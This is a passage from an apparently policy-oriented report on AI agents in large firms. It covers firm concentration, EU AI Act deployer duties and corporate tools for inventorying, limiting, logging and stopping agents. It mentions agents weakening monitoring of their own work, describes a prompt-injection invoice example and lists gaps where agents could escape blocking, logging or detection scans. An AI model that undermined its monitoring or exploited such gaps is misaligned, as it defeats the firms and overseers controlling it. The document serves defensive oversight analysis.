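The pattern seems to have faded since. Firooz and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different measure of AI use, the share of a firm's job adverts that list AI skills. They also found that concentration rose with AI use in 2010 to 2018, but the relationship almost vanished in 2019 to 2025. The coefficient for the largest firm's share of its industry's sales fell from 0.081 to 0.001, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

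That could mean that smaller firms have begun to catch up, but job adverts have probably also become a worse measure of AI use, because a company that subscribes to a ready-made agent doesn't need to hire an AI specialist. The concentration figures come from listed companies, so they leave out most small firms. Each of the two regressions covers fewer than 90 industries.

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what firms do after they start paying for AI. It uses Ramp's matched payment and workforce records for 21,559 US firms between January 2021 and February 2026. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The third of adopters with the highest early spending per employee counted as heavy adopters, and the rest as light adopters.

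Adopters were already growing faster than other firms before they bought any AI, so Kharazian and colleagues compared each adopter with firms that had not yet adopted AI but would later do so at a similar intensity. Relative to these firms, heavy adopters' headcount rose by 10.2% over the first two years, and their entry-level headcount by 12%. Light adopters showed no clear change. The result for heavy adopters is somewhat less certain because their headcount had already diverged from the comparison group's in three of the eleven earlier months the researchers checked.

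| | Light adopters | Heavy adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average staff before adoption | 193 | 27 |
| Combined staff | about 768,000 | about 44,000 |
| Early AI spending per employee per month | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Change in headcount over two years | −0.6% (not statistically significant) | +10.2% |

The gains therefore came almost entirely from heavy users, but these firms were small. A 10.2% increase on their 44,000 staff is about 4,500 jobs. A 0.6% fall among the light adopters' 768,000 staff would cancel that out, and a change that small is below what the study could reliably detect. This calculation is rough because the estimates are averages across firms, not weighted by firm size. Still, the firms that AI changed most employed very few of the sample's workers, so the study provides little evidence about large deployers.

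The best evidence here on large firms is what their executives expect. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 senior financial executives in the United States near the end of 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, 2026). The median firm with at least 500 employees planned to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, while the median smaller firm planned to spend $12,500. Large firms planned to spend less per employee, $258 compared with $357 at smaller firms.

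Baslandze and colleagues used the executives' answers about revenue and employment to calculate that AI would raise revenue per worker in 2026 by 2.41% at large firms and 1.62% at small ones. If large firms had half of all sales, they would get about 60% of the total gain at these rates, mostly because of their size and only slightly because AI helped them more. The large-firm category also starts at 500 employees, so it includes thousands of American companies, far more than the few dozen firms in a superstar account.

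Large firms expected AI to reduce their workforce in 2026, while small firms expected it to increase theirs slightly. Weighted to represent the whole economy, their answers imply a loss of about 502,000 jobs, or less than 0.4% of the total. About three-quarters of the losses would be in finance and high-skill services. An authority that monitored only large deployers would therefore miss much of the hiring, even though it would see most of the cuts.

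These forecasts come from people with an interest in how their firms' AI spending turns out. Executives also reported larger productivity gains than their firms' revenue and employment figures implied. Baslandze and colleagues think the extra revenue may take time to arrive, as it did with earlier technologies, but some of the executives may be too optimistic.

### Will the concentration last?

Firooz and colleagues built a model of the economy to explain why AI might first increase concentration and then reduce it. Each firm in the model decides whether to pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. At first, only the most productive firms, which are also the largest, find it worthwhile. As AI gets better or cheaper, these firms produce at lower cost and take sales from the rest. Eventually AI becomes cheap enough for smaller firms to adopt, and they win back some of those sales.

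In the model, the largest 10% of firms have their highest share of sales when about 15% of firms have adopted AI. About 18% of US firms have adopted it, according to the Census-based survey by Bonney and colleagues, so Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall as AI spreads further. The same rise and fall occurs in the model even when firms can improve AI with their own data, which might be expected to give large firms a permanent lead.

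The prediction is tentative. When the model is fitted to match several features of the US economy at once, its adoption rate is 15.2%, almost exactly at the peak, so a small change in the assumptions could put the present economy on either side of it. The paper is also marked as an incomplete draft. It compares economies that have already settled down and does not estimate how long the move from one to another would take.

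The answer also depends on whether adoption means using AI in general or using agents. If far fewer firms have adopted agents, agents could still be on the rising part of the curve. The model's prediction is also about sales of ordinary goods and services, so small firms could regain customers with the help of a few cheap agents while a handful of companies still ran most of the agents in the economy.

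Hadfield and Koh give reasons to expect AI agents to make firms much larger. Economists have long argued that human weaknesses limit how large a firm can grow. Information gets lost as it passes between people, and employees may slack off or pursue their own aims, so managers have to monitor them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers might be able to design them not to shirk. A firm with many agents could also use data from their work to improve every copy, which would give the firm with the most agents a growing advantage.

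Hadfield and Koh also describe a model in which cheaper coordination leads firms to merge across industries, until a few large companies replace many specialists. That would reverse a trend found by Autor and colleagues, in which the largest firm in an industry went from being active in an average of 13 other industries in 1982 to fewer than nine by 2012. Amazon was an exception, having spread into many lines of business.

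Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, show that better agents could make firms either smaller or larger. The paper, from Google DeepMind, separates an agent's competence at its own tasks from its ability to coordinate with others. A more competent workforce produces more at any size of firm. Coordination determines how large a firm can grow before the difficulty of working together outweighs the benefits of dividing up the work. In the paper's introductory example, the most productive number of workers is:

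best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − *c*) − 1

where *c* is the workers' average ability to coordinate. At 0.75, the value the example gives to most human workers, the best size is six. At 0.9 it is between 16 and 17, and at 0.97 it is about 57. Once *c* reaches 1, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. The authors admit that this particular formula is "a little 'ad hoc'", and their general model relies on broader assumptions.

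If agents become more competent but still coordinate badly, firms may shrink, because a manager with a few agents can do what used to take a whole team. If the agents' coordination passes the threshold, the market can tip suddenly towards one giant firm. Further gains in competence would then shrink that firm, since fewer agents could produce everything its customers wanted. Imas and colleagues present these as scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not as forecasts.

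Current agents appear not to have reached the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, often because they lost information in handoffs or worked at cross purposes. Those figures are old for this field, but the paper also reports a more recent problem at OpenAI, where researchers who run thousands of agents on mathematical problems still find it hard to make them divide up the work because the agents tend to end up working separately.

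Past changes in technology have sometimes favoured large firms and sometimes smaller ones. Firooz and colleagues describe research by Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026), who found that cheaper computing, such as Amazon's cloud services, helped large firms with a lot of data. Later advances in processing raw data, including the language models behind today's agents, helped smaller firms that had used little AI before. Even if agents produced a few giant firms, these might be new companies that had displaced today's large deployers.

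None of these studies measures how much of agents' economic effect comes from a fixed set of firms. To find out, researchers would have to choose the firms in advance, follow their agent use and output for several years, and estimate how they would have done without agents. They could then use Gabaix's formula to convert each firm's gain into a share of the total. The McKinsey study suggests the answer would not hold for long, since about a third of its most important firms had dropped off the list within four years.

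## What does the law already require of firms that deploy AI agents?

Several governments have written rules for firms that use AI, but they wrote few of them with agents in mind. The most detailed are in the EU AI Act, which will require some deployers to supervise their systems, keep records and stop using a system that becomes dangerous. Most of these duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and they begin in December 2027 at the earliest. The retailer's invoice agent can move money without anyone watching, but almost none of these duties would apply to it.

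### Which agents count as high-risk

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission expects that agents will typically qualify as AI systems, so the ordinary rules for AI systems apply to them. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Any other system can be high-risk only if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. The Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the examples of software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan.

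Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, judged from its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The retailer's invoice agent is not high-risk because paying suppliers is not on the list, but an agent that ranks the retailer's job applicants is high-risk.

This test does not depend on how autonomous the agent is. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement cannot take a system out of the high-risk class. Hiring tools may be high-risk if they materially influence a decision, even when a person makes the final choice (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). An agent that ranks CVs can therefore be high-risk even if every suggestion goes to a recruiter, while an agent that pays invoices unsupervised is not.

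This is defensible if the aim is to protect people's safety and fundamental rights, since a biased ranking can deprive someone of a job, while a forged invoice usually costs a company money. But it fits poorly with how firms use agents, because heavy spending on AI goes mostly into software development, which is also not in Annex III. A company could be among the heaviest users of agents in Europe and have no high-risk systems.

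General-purpose office agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the agent screening job applicants.

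Read literally, the Commission's draft guidelines could cover far more deployers than the Commission seems to want. The Act's duties fall on deployers of high-risk *systems*, so a firm that used a broadly marketed agent only to write up meetings might have to meet all of them. But the draft also describes the high-risk category as limited and proportionate, which suggests a narrower aim. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

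An agent's classification can also change after a firm installs it. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of an agent that summarises documents. If someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants, it has a new and possibly high-risk use. AAIF advises teams to check the classification whenever they change an agent's purpose, data access, tools or affected users. In a large company, this check depends on someone knowing that a team has made such a change.

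### What the deployer of a high-risk agent must do

Suppose the retailer buys an agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and invites the best ones to interview. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what the retailer would have to do.

The retailer would first have to use the agent according to the provider's instructions, and take technical and organisational measures to ensure this. If the instructions require a recruiter's approval for every rejection, the retailer could remove the agent's ability to send rejections. The duty is less useful for anything the instructions don't cover, which may include the calendar or messaging tools that the retailer connects six months later.

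The retailer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It can organise this work as it likes, provided it carries out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. Article 26 sets no limit on how many decisions one person may review, although a regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time to read them.

To the extent that the retailer controls the system's input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The retailer's control is fairly clear when a recruiter uploads a folder of CVs. But an agent that searches the web for more about each applicant chooses part of its own input, and Article 26 does not specify whether the retailer still controls that part.

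Once the agent is running, the retailer must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the retailer has reason to think that the agent may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authority. It has further reporting duties if there is a serious incident. The duty to suspend use comes closest to the power to intervene that oversight needs, but the retailer can meet it only if it has a way to stop the agent. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them under financial law.

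The retailer must keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the agent runs on a vendor's servers and the contract gives the retailer no copy of the logs, the retailer may have nothing to keep. A large customer could probably negotiate for a copy, but Article 26 does not require it to try.

The retailer must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. If it also used an agent to evaluate shop staff, it would have to tell the staff and their representatives beforehand. The retailer must cooperate with the authorities and use the provider's information in any data protection impact assessment that privacy law requires. Public authorities that use high-risk systems must also register their use, and they may not use a system that is missing from the EU database.

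Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment. EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* describes this as a duty for bodies governed by public law. The duty also covers private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge individuals' creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. The retailer would not need an assessment for its hiring agent, but it would need one for an agent that decided which shoppers could have a store credit card.

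The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what happens if things go wrong. The deployer must then notify the authority of the results. Deployers may find it difficult to say in advance how often they will use an agent, because one instruction can set off hundreds of actions. A 2026 amendment allows deployers to reuse parts of their data protection assessments and instructs the EU's AI Office to provide a questionnaire.

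Article 26 does not require a firm to keep an inventory of its AI agents. It requires regular reports to the authority only from deployers that use certain biometric identification systems in criminal investigations. An authority would therefore learn about most high-risk agents only by asking or after a problem occurs.

A few duties apply to ordinary agents too. Deployers must not use AI for practices the Act bans, such as harmful manipulation. They must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although under the 2026 amendment they need not guarantee any particular level of it. Transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain. These rules require some deployers to disclose deepfakes, for instance, but the provider of an AI system is mainly responsible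 for making sure people know they are dealing with one. None of these duties would require the retailer to put a payment limit on its invoice agent or keep a record of what the agent paid.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

A firm that uses AI can also acquire the much heavier duties of a provider. Under Article 25, the European Commission explains, this happens if the firm:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
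- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk; or
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these matters most for agents, because a firm can change an agent's purpose by writing new instructions. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) warns that an organisation may become a provider by creating an agent to sift CVs or manage performance, even if it played no part in the original development.

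The firm would then need a risk management system, technical documentation, a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the agent in use. It would also have to assess whether the agent conforms to the Act. It could assess a hiring agent itself, since biometrics is currently the only Annex III use that outside bodies assess.

Even if the retailer uses an agent in the same way, whether it becomes a provider can depend on how the vendor describes the agent. Suppose the retailer buys a general office agent and uses it to rank job applicants. If the vendor advertised the agent for almost any task, the draft guidelines would already treat it as high-risk, with the vendor as the provider and the retailer only a deployer. If the vendor had clearly and consistently excluded hiring, the retailer would have changed the agent's purpose and become the provider.

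The retailer might also get no help from the original provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, requires the original provider to give a new provider documentation, information about known failures and technical access for testing. This requirement does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. The exception protects the original provider from customers who ignore its terms, but it leaves the new provider responsible for an agent it may be unable to examine properly.

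Large companies may cross this line more often than small ones because they are more likely to have engineers who build and adapt agents. If so, the Act will place heavier duties on some large deployers, even though it doesn't mention their size.

### When the duties begin and who enforces them

High-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. The amendment, adopted in July 2026, moved them to the following dates:

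| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. They left Article 26 unchanged but told the Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply it. Those guidelines could resolve some of the questions about agents, such as whether a firm controls data that its agent finds for itself.

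If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to that system only after a significant change in its design. The exemption covers later copies of the same type and model. It also covers deployers, because the rule refers to "operators", which includes them. A retailer could start using a hiring agent in 2028 and have none of the high-risk duties, as long as the product was on the market before December 2027 and its design had not changed significantly since.

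Agents may not stay exempt for long, because vendors often replace the underlying model or add tools. But the amendment does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant design change. If a new model doesn't count, an agent could become far more capable and remain exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Enforcement is split between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office has exclusive authority over most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Its authority covers deployers only if they belong to the same group. National authorities supervise all other deployers.

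If the retailer uses a hiring agent that OpenAI built on its own model, the AI Office would oversee OpenAI and a national authority would oversee the retailer. A national inspector who suspected a fault in the agent itself would have to ask the AI Office to act, and could wait up to four months to hear whether it would. If the retailer bought the agent from an independent software company, national authorities would normally oversee both businesses. In either case, no single authority would see everything a multinational does with its agents across Europe.

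### Can product rules govern software that changes in use?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents undermine the Act's assumptions that an AI system has clear boundaries when a firm starts to use it, that its risks are fairly stable, and that responsibility is clearly divided between companies. These assumptions do not hold for agents that gain new tools during use.

One of their examples is accuracy. Providers of high-risk systems must declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. That works for image-recognition software, because a tester can compare its answers with the correct ones. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and often no single answer is correct.

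The weakness also affects deployers, because Article 26 requires them to use and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the provider could not foresee how an agent would behave with a particular firm's tools, the instructions will not cover what the firm should look for.

The European Commission considers the Act's definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents", and it has a reasonable case. The definition of an AI system allows for varying autonomy and for adaptation after deployment. High-risk providers must manage risks continuously and monitor their products after sale, and deployers must suspend a system that becomes dangerous. A change of purpose can bring an agent into the high-risk class. The Commission can add uses that meet the Act's conditions to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, without a new law, and it must review the list every year.

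Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the Act's definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). That worry seems exaggerated, because the definition includes decisions that influence "physical or virtual environments", and an instruction to a bank is surely such a decision.

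The Commission's argument is weaker on how well the rules fit agents. Suppose the retailer's invoice agent could at first only read the ledger, and the retailer later let it pay suppliers. Its purpose, handling invoices, would be much the same, so it would stay outside the high-risk class even though it could now do far more damage. Under the Act, autonomy and tool use are factors in deciding which *models* pose systemic risks, but the resulting duties fall on developers. Gardhouse and colleagues are most persuasive about agents that never count as high-risk, because the Act's provisions for monitoring and suspension do not cover them.

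The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary" and has sought outside help to evaluate their safety. In September 2026, a spokesperson told reporters that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The remark came after developers' models broke into real companies' systems during tests, so it is not evidence that the rules for deployers are adequate.

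### Rules in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, the IMDA guidance described earlier, is voluntary, so a firm would not break the law just by ignoring it. It recommends that organisations deploying agents limit risks in advance, make particular people accountable, build in technical controls and prepare the staff who will use the agents. Its risk factors include what an agent can reach and whether its actions can be undone. The retailer's invoice agent would deserve close attention because it can write to a bank account and a payment may be hard to recover.

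Colorado's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, took an approach closer to the EU's. It covered AI that played a substantial part in consequential decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing, so it would not have covered an invoice agent either. Deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and carry out yearly impact assessments. The state postponed the law and has since revised it as a law on automated decisions. The 2024 text therefore does not describe what Colorado now requires, but it shows how a legislature can regulate deployers.

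California and New York chose to regulate developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law would impose duties on a bank for running 50,000 agents on models it had bought.

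### Do the duties grow with the size of the firm?

None of these rules singles out large deployers. California's law has a size threshold, but it applies to developers, and only those with annual revenue above $500 million face the law's fullest duties. Colorado's 2024 law excused deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from some requirements if they met certain conditions, including not training the system on their own data. It treated deployers above that threshold much the same, whether they had 60 employees or 60,000.

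The EU AI Act makes concessions to smaller companies. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended several of them to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the usual definition of a small or medium-sized business. Most of the concessions, such as simpler technical documentation, are for providers. A ten-person recruitment agency and a multinational that use the same hiring agent have the same basic duties under Article 26, though the multinational will need to do more to meet them.

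Size has a larger effect on the penalties. The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms and small mid-caps, it is whichever is lower. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €3 million, and a multinational with a turnover of €50 billion up to €1.5 billion. The larger fine gives the multinational a stronger reason to handle high-risk agents carefully, but no reason to watch the thousands of agents that the Act does not class as high-risk.

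## What can a large firm see and stop when agents work on its systems?

A firm can supervise an agent without understanding the model inside it. To do so, it must control what the agent can reach, keep its own record of what the agent does, and be able to stop it. Companies already supervise powerful employees this way. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that companies should treat AI models the same way.

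In corporate security, an insider risk is someone with legitimate access who could do damage through malice, by mistake or because an attacker has taken over their account. Nadella does not assume that models are malicious. The argument starts from the fact that engineers cannot trace a model's behaviour to a particular piece of code, as they can with traditional software. Companies nonetheless give models sensitive data and let them take critical actions, and they remain responsible for those actions whatever assurances a provider gives. Nadella therefore wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", so that the developer supplies the model and the company using it decides what the model can do.

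This works only if the controls sit outside the model. Nadella cites a security principle from the 1970s that software should be unable to bypass or alter the mechanisms that limit its permissions. The risk is real, because agents have sometimes weakened the monitoring of their own work. A second model can check the first, but a firm that relied on this alone would be trusting a second system it could not explain.

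The comparison with employees has limits. An agent can make thousands of payments in a day, far more than a dishonest clerk could, and it can't be deterred by the threat of prison. If the retailer replaced forty clerks with forty copies of one agent, a forged invoice that fooled one copy would probably fool them all. Following Nadella's advice not to depend on a single model for any important outcome would help prevent this. Microsoft sells both AI agents and tools for supervising them, so it benefits if customers accept responsibility for agents and buy the tools. But the central point does not depend on Microsoft's motives, since the retailer already decides who may give instructions to its bank.

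### From the inventory to the off switch

Microsoft's Agent 365, on general sale since May 2026, shows what supervision involves. It works with Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own accounts on a company's systems. The details below come from Microsoft's documentation, which describes what the products should do but is not evidence of how well they do it.

Supervision starts with an agent inventory, which lists each of the firm's agents with its owner, permissions and purpose. Microsoft's Agent 365 lists agents from Microsoft, other suppliers and the firm's own staff. Microsoft says administrators can use it to find agents that have no owner, are waiting for approval, carry serious security risks or have produced errors. According to Microsoft (2026), organisations registered more than 50 million agents in roughly the first six months. Microsoft defines "agent" broadly, so this total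 probably includes many assistants that only answer questions using a company's files.

The inventory also has gaps. Agents built on another company's platform appear only if Agent 365 supports the platform and an administrator has connected it. Microsoft also says that administrators can see unfinished drafts from only one of its agent-building tools. A draft they can't see could do harm if an employee tests it on real invoices.

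The second part is a separate identity for each agent. If the invoice agent logs in with the clerk's account, the bank's records will show that the clerk made every payment, and the retailer cannot cut off the agent without also cutting off the clerk. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives the agent its own identifier, and the agent can have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for it. Microsoft also offers a way to transfer the role automatically when a sponsor leaves the company or changes jobs, so that the agent is not left without one.

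Each identity comes from a template that Microsoft calls a blueprint. The retailer might run one copy of its invoice agent for each of twelve countries, all from one blueprint. An administrator could in one step change the permissions of all twelve or disable them. Microsoft describes this for a set of sales agents.

Giving agents their own identities is not enough to make their actions easy to identify in the logs. Microsoft acknowledges that its audit logs do not distinguish agents from other kinds of account by default. Some agents also have a second account for systems that accept only user accounts, and the log records what they do through it as a user's actions. An investigator has to look up the account's identifier to find out whether it belongs to a person.

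The third part is narrow permissions. Microsoft recommends giving an agent access only to the applications and data it needs for its tasks. A firm can also set rules that tighten when an agent's behaviour looks risky, for example when it opens unfamiliar resources or makes many sign-in attempts. The retailer could let its agent read the ledger and pay existing suppliers, but not add new ones. Narrow permissions limit the damage from a mistake but don't prevent it. An agent that can pay existing suppliers can still pay a forged invoice that appears to come from one of them.

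The firm can also see logs of what the agent did. Agent 365 can record each run, the tools the agent used, its calls to a model, how long they took and any errors. Microsoft deletes these records after 30 days and stores none from before the customer signed up. If the real supplier complains after 45 days that it has not been paid, the record of the agent's run will be gone unless the retailer kept a copy. Thirty days would also fall short of the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping the logs of high-risk systems.

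Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* describes a service that inspects an agent's request to use a tool before the tool runs. If the request looks suspicious, the service blocks it, notifies the user and alerts the security team. The service mainly targets prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a line in an invoice telling it to use a different bank account. Such a service may be much less able to detect a forged invoice that contains no hidden instructions.

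The alerts also depend on setup. Microsoft warns that if the retailer has not connected the service to the rest of its Microsoft software, the service still blocks attacks but its alerts do not reach the security team's portal, so the retailer would not learn of the attacks.

The firm can require a person to approve high-stakes actions before the agent takes them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* places these approval checkpoints in the harness, the software that turns a model's output into actions. The approval requests in Agent 365's inventory are for deciding whether staff may use an agent at all. To have a person approve each large payment, the retailer would need to configure the harness or, better, its payment system, where the agent cannot skip the step. Approval is best suited to actions that could do serious harm and are hard to undo, such as changing a supplier's bank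 details.

The last part is the power to halt an agent and reverse what it did. Nadella wants an authorised person to be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. Agent 365 offers several ways to stop an agent, and they do different things:

| Action | Effect | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Stops people across the organisation from using the agent | For agents built with two of Microsoft's tools, applies only in Copilot Chat |
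| Disable the blueprint | Shuts down every agent made from it | Also stops copies that were working properly |
| Delete | Permanently removes the agent and its files | Irreversible, and could destroy evidence |

Blocking an agent may not stop it from running. Microsoft states that blocking an agent built with SharePoint or Foundry affects only its availability in Copilot Chat, its workplace chatbot. The retailer's invoice agent starts when an email arrives, without anyone opening a chat window, so if the retailer had built it with Foundry, it might keep running after an administrator clicked "block". Microsoft describes disabling the blueprint as instant, which makes it the better choice in an emergency, though the retailer should test whether this also interrupts a payment run that has already begun.

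None of these actions reverses what the agent has already done. Only the bank can recall a payment, and the recall may fail if the recipient has moved the money. Stopping the agent partway through a task also creates problems. If it has paid 300 of 500 invoices but recorded only 250 of those payments in the ledger, someone has to find the other 50 in the logs, or the retailer may pay those invoices twice.

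### Who holds which record

Organisations other than the retailer also have records of the agent's work. Suppose the agent pays a forged invoice, using a model that the developer runs on its own servers.

| Organisation | What it can record | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The text sent to the model and the reply, including the request to pay | Whether the payment went through, and whether the supplier was genuine |
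| Intermediary | The agent's steps inside the accounting software, and the customer's settings | What happened in the retailer's other systems |
| Retailer | The agent's permissions, the bank instruction, the ledger entry and the real supplier's complaint | What happened inside the model |
| Outside observer | Perhaps a public complaint | Almost everything else |

To a model's developer, a request to pay a forged invoice can look the same as a request to pay a real one. A retailer using the agent can check the payment against its delivery records and find that the goods never arrived. This is the strongest technical argument for involving deployers, because often only they can connect an agent's actions to their consequences. Without their records, an authority could establish that a model had generated a payment request, but not that the payment did any harm.

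The argument depends on the deployer having the records. Microsoft explains that for agents from other companies, Agent 365 receives only the data that the agent's developer chooses to send. If the maker of the accounting software sends nothing, the retailer may see the payment on its bank statement but not the steps that led to it. A large customer can demand these records before signing a contract, but a corner shop probably has to accept whatever the vendor provides.

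Developers can also see patterns that deployers cannot. If the same forged invoice fools agents at 200 companies, each company sees one bad payment, while a developer that reviews its traffic could notice the pattern. If a deployer ran the model on its own machines, the developer would not see that traffic. No one has a complete record in either case, so an authority reconstructing a serious failure would need to combine records from the developer and the deployer.

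In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 experts about whether outsiders could use public information to detect AI systems working outside human control. They identified 12 kinds of trace, including conversations that users post online, public software repositories, purchasing records and unexpected connections between computers.

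Bollinger and colleagues are more optimistic than the table suggests. They consider detection from public sources partly feasible and worth building now. But they conclude that public sources alone are not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most revealing traces, such as the developer's internal request logs, are private. They have not tested their methods on confirmed cases, since they know of none. An ordinary invoice error would be even harder to spot from outside, because it leaves none of the dramatic signs they looked for.

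Agents can also be monitored from outside the firm that deploys them. Most advanced agents send their requests to a small number of cloud providers, and Bollinger and colleagues consider this traffic the most reliable place to detect unusual activity. An authority with access to it could find out that a company was running far more agents than it had declared, but not whether those agents were paying the right suppliers.

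Training an advanced model requires so much computing power that governments can hope to find and count the companies doing it. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) points out that turning a finished model into a working agent does not require this much computing power. An outside authority can therefore identify the main developers much more easily than it can identify the firms with the most agents, let alone learn what those agents do.

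Even the deployer cannot see inside another organisation's systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from systems in which agents from several organisations interact. If the packaging supplier also uses an agent, the retailer can read the messages between its own agent and the supplier's, but it cannot inspect or stop the supplier's agent. If the two agents repeatedly agree on the wrong price, neither company will be able to fully explain why from its own logs.

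### Agents that nobody registered

An inventory is only useful if it is reasonably complete, and unregistered agents are probably common. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI at work in ways that broke their employer's rules. The survey covers all AI, so much of the rule-breaking probably involved chatbots rather than agents. The paper also cites a security vendor's estimate that companies know of only about a third of the AI in use on their systems, though the vendor benefits from a low figure.

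Canale and Soulis built a detector for agents on Windows computers. They tested it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents and nine ordinary programs, and repeated the test five times. The detector found every agent in most of the runs. It raised no false alarms on programs that behaved like agents but did not use an AI service. Two simpler detectors wrongly flagged all of those programs.

The result is encouraging, but a test on one computer doesn't show how well the program would work across 50,000 laptops. The program cannot detect agents that run in the cloud, and it detected an intermittently active agent in about one scan in three. Repeated scanning would help: if each hourly scan had an independent one-in-three chance of finding such an agent, eight scans over a working day would find it about 96% of the time. In practice, the chances are unlikely to be independent, and an agent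 that always runs between scans could go unnoticed for weeks.

Commercial tools are also starting to detect and block agents. Microsoft has added a page to Agent 365 that lists the computers running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and lets administrators block it. The company plans to cover more products. This kind of detection works best on agents whose makers are well known, because a short script that an accountant wrote with an AI assistant, for example, has no brand name to look for.

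Large firms have some advantages in finding agents, such as security teams and control over employees' laptops, but they also have more employees who could start one. A regulator that asked for a firm's inventory of agents would therefore need to ask how the firm had searched for unlisted ones, since a short list could mean either that the firm had few agents or that it had not looked for them.

### How closely people supervise agents now

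The best evidence on supervision in practice comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and received 306 survey responses. They focused on the 86 that described systems already in use or on trial.

Of the 67 systems for which there were answers, 62 (about 93%) served human users, and the others served other software. Just over half of the systems were for the firm's own employees. Pan and colleagues take the result to mean that people could oversee these agents directly, which is plausible for an assistant that drafts a reply for a salesperson to check. But an agent can serve a person who doesn't check its work. For example, the retailer's clerk can benefit from the invoice agent without reading any invoices.

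In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The teams often chose simple designs, giving up some capability to make the agents more predictable. Several also started with internal users, because mistakes there did less damage and staff were available to catch them. To judge how well an agent worked, 74% of the teams relied mainly on people.

The study shows that close supervision was feasible and common among these teams in 2025, but not how common it is now or among firms in general. The survey reached many respondents through the researchers' own networks and through events for agent builders, and the researchers warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. Agents now take on much longer tasks, and a limit of ten steps would defeat the purpose of many of them.

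As agents do more, their supervisors have more to check. If a company's software developers use agents to propose twice as many code changes, and the company later reverses the same share of them as before, it will reverse twice as many changes.

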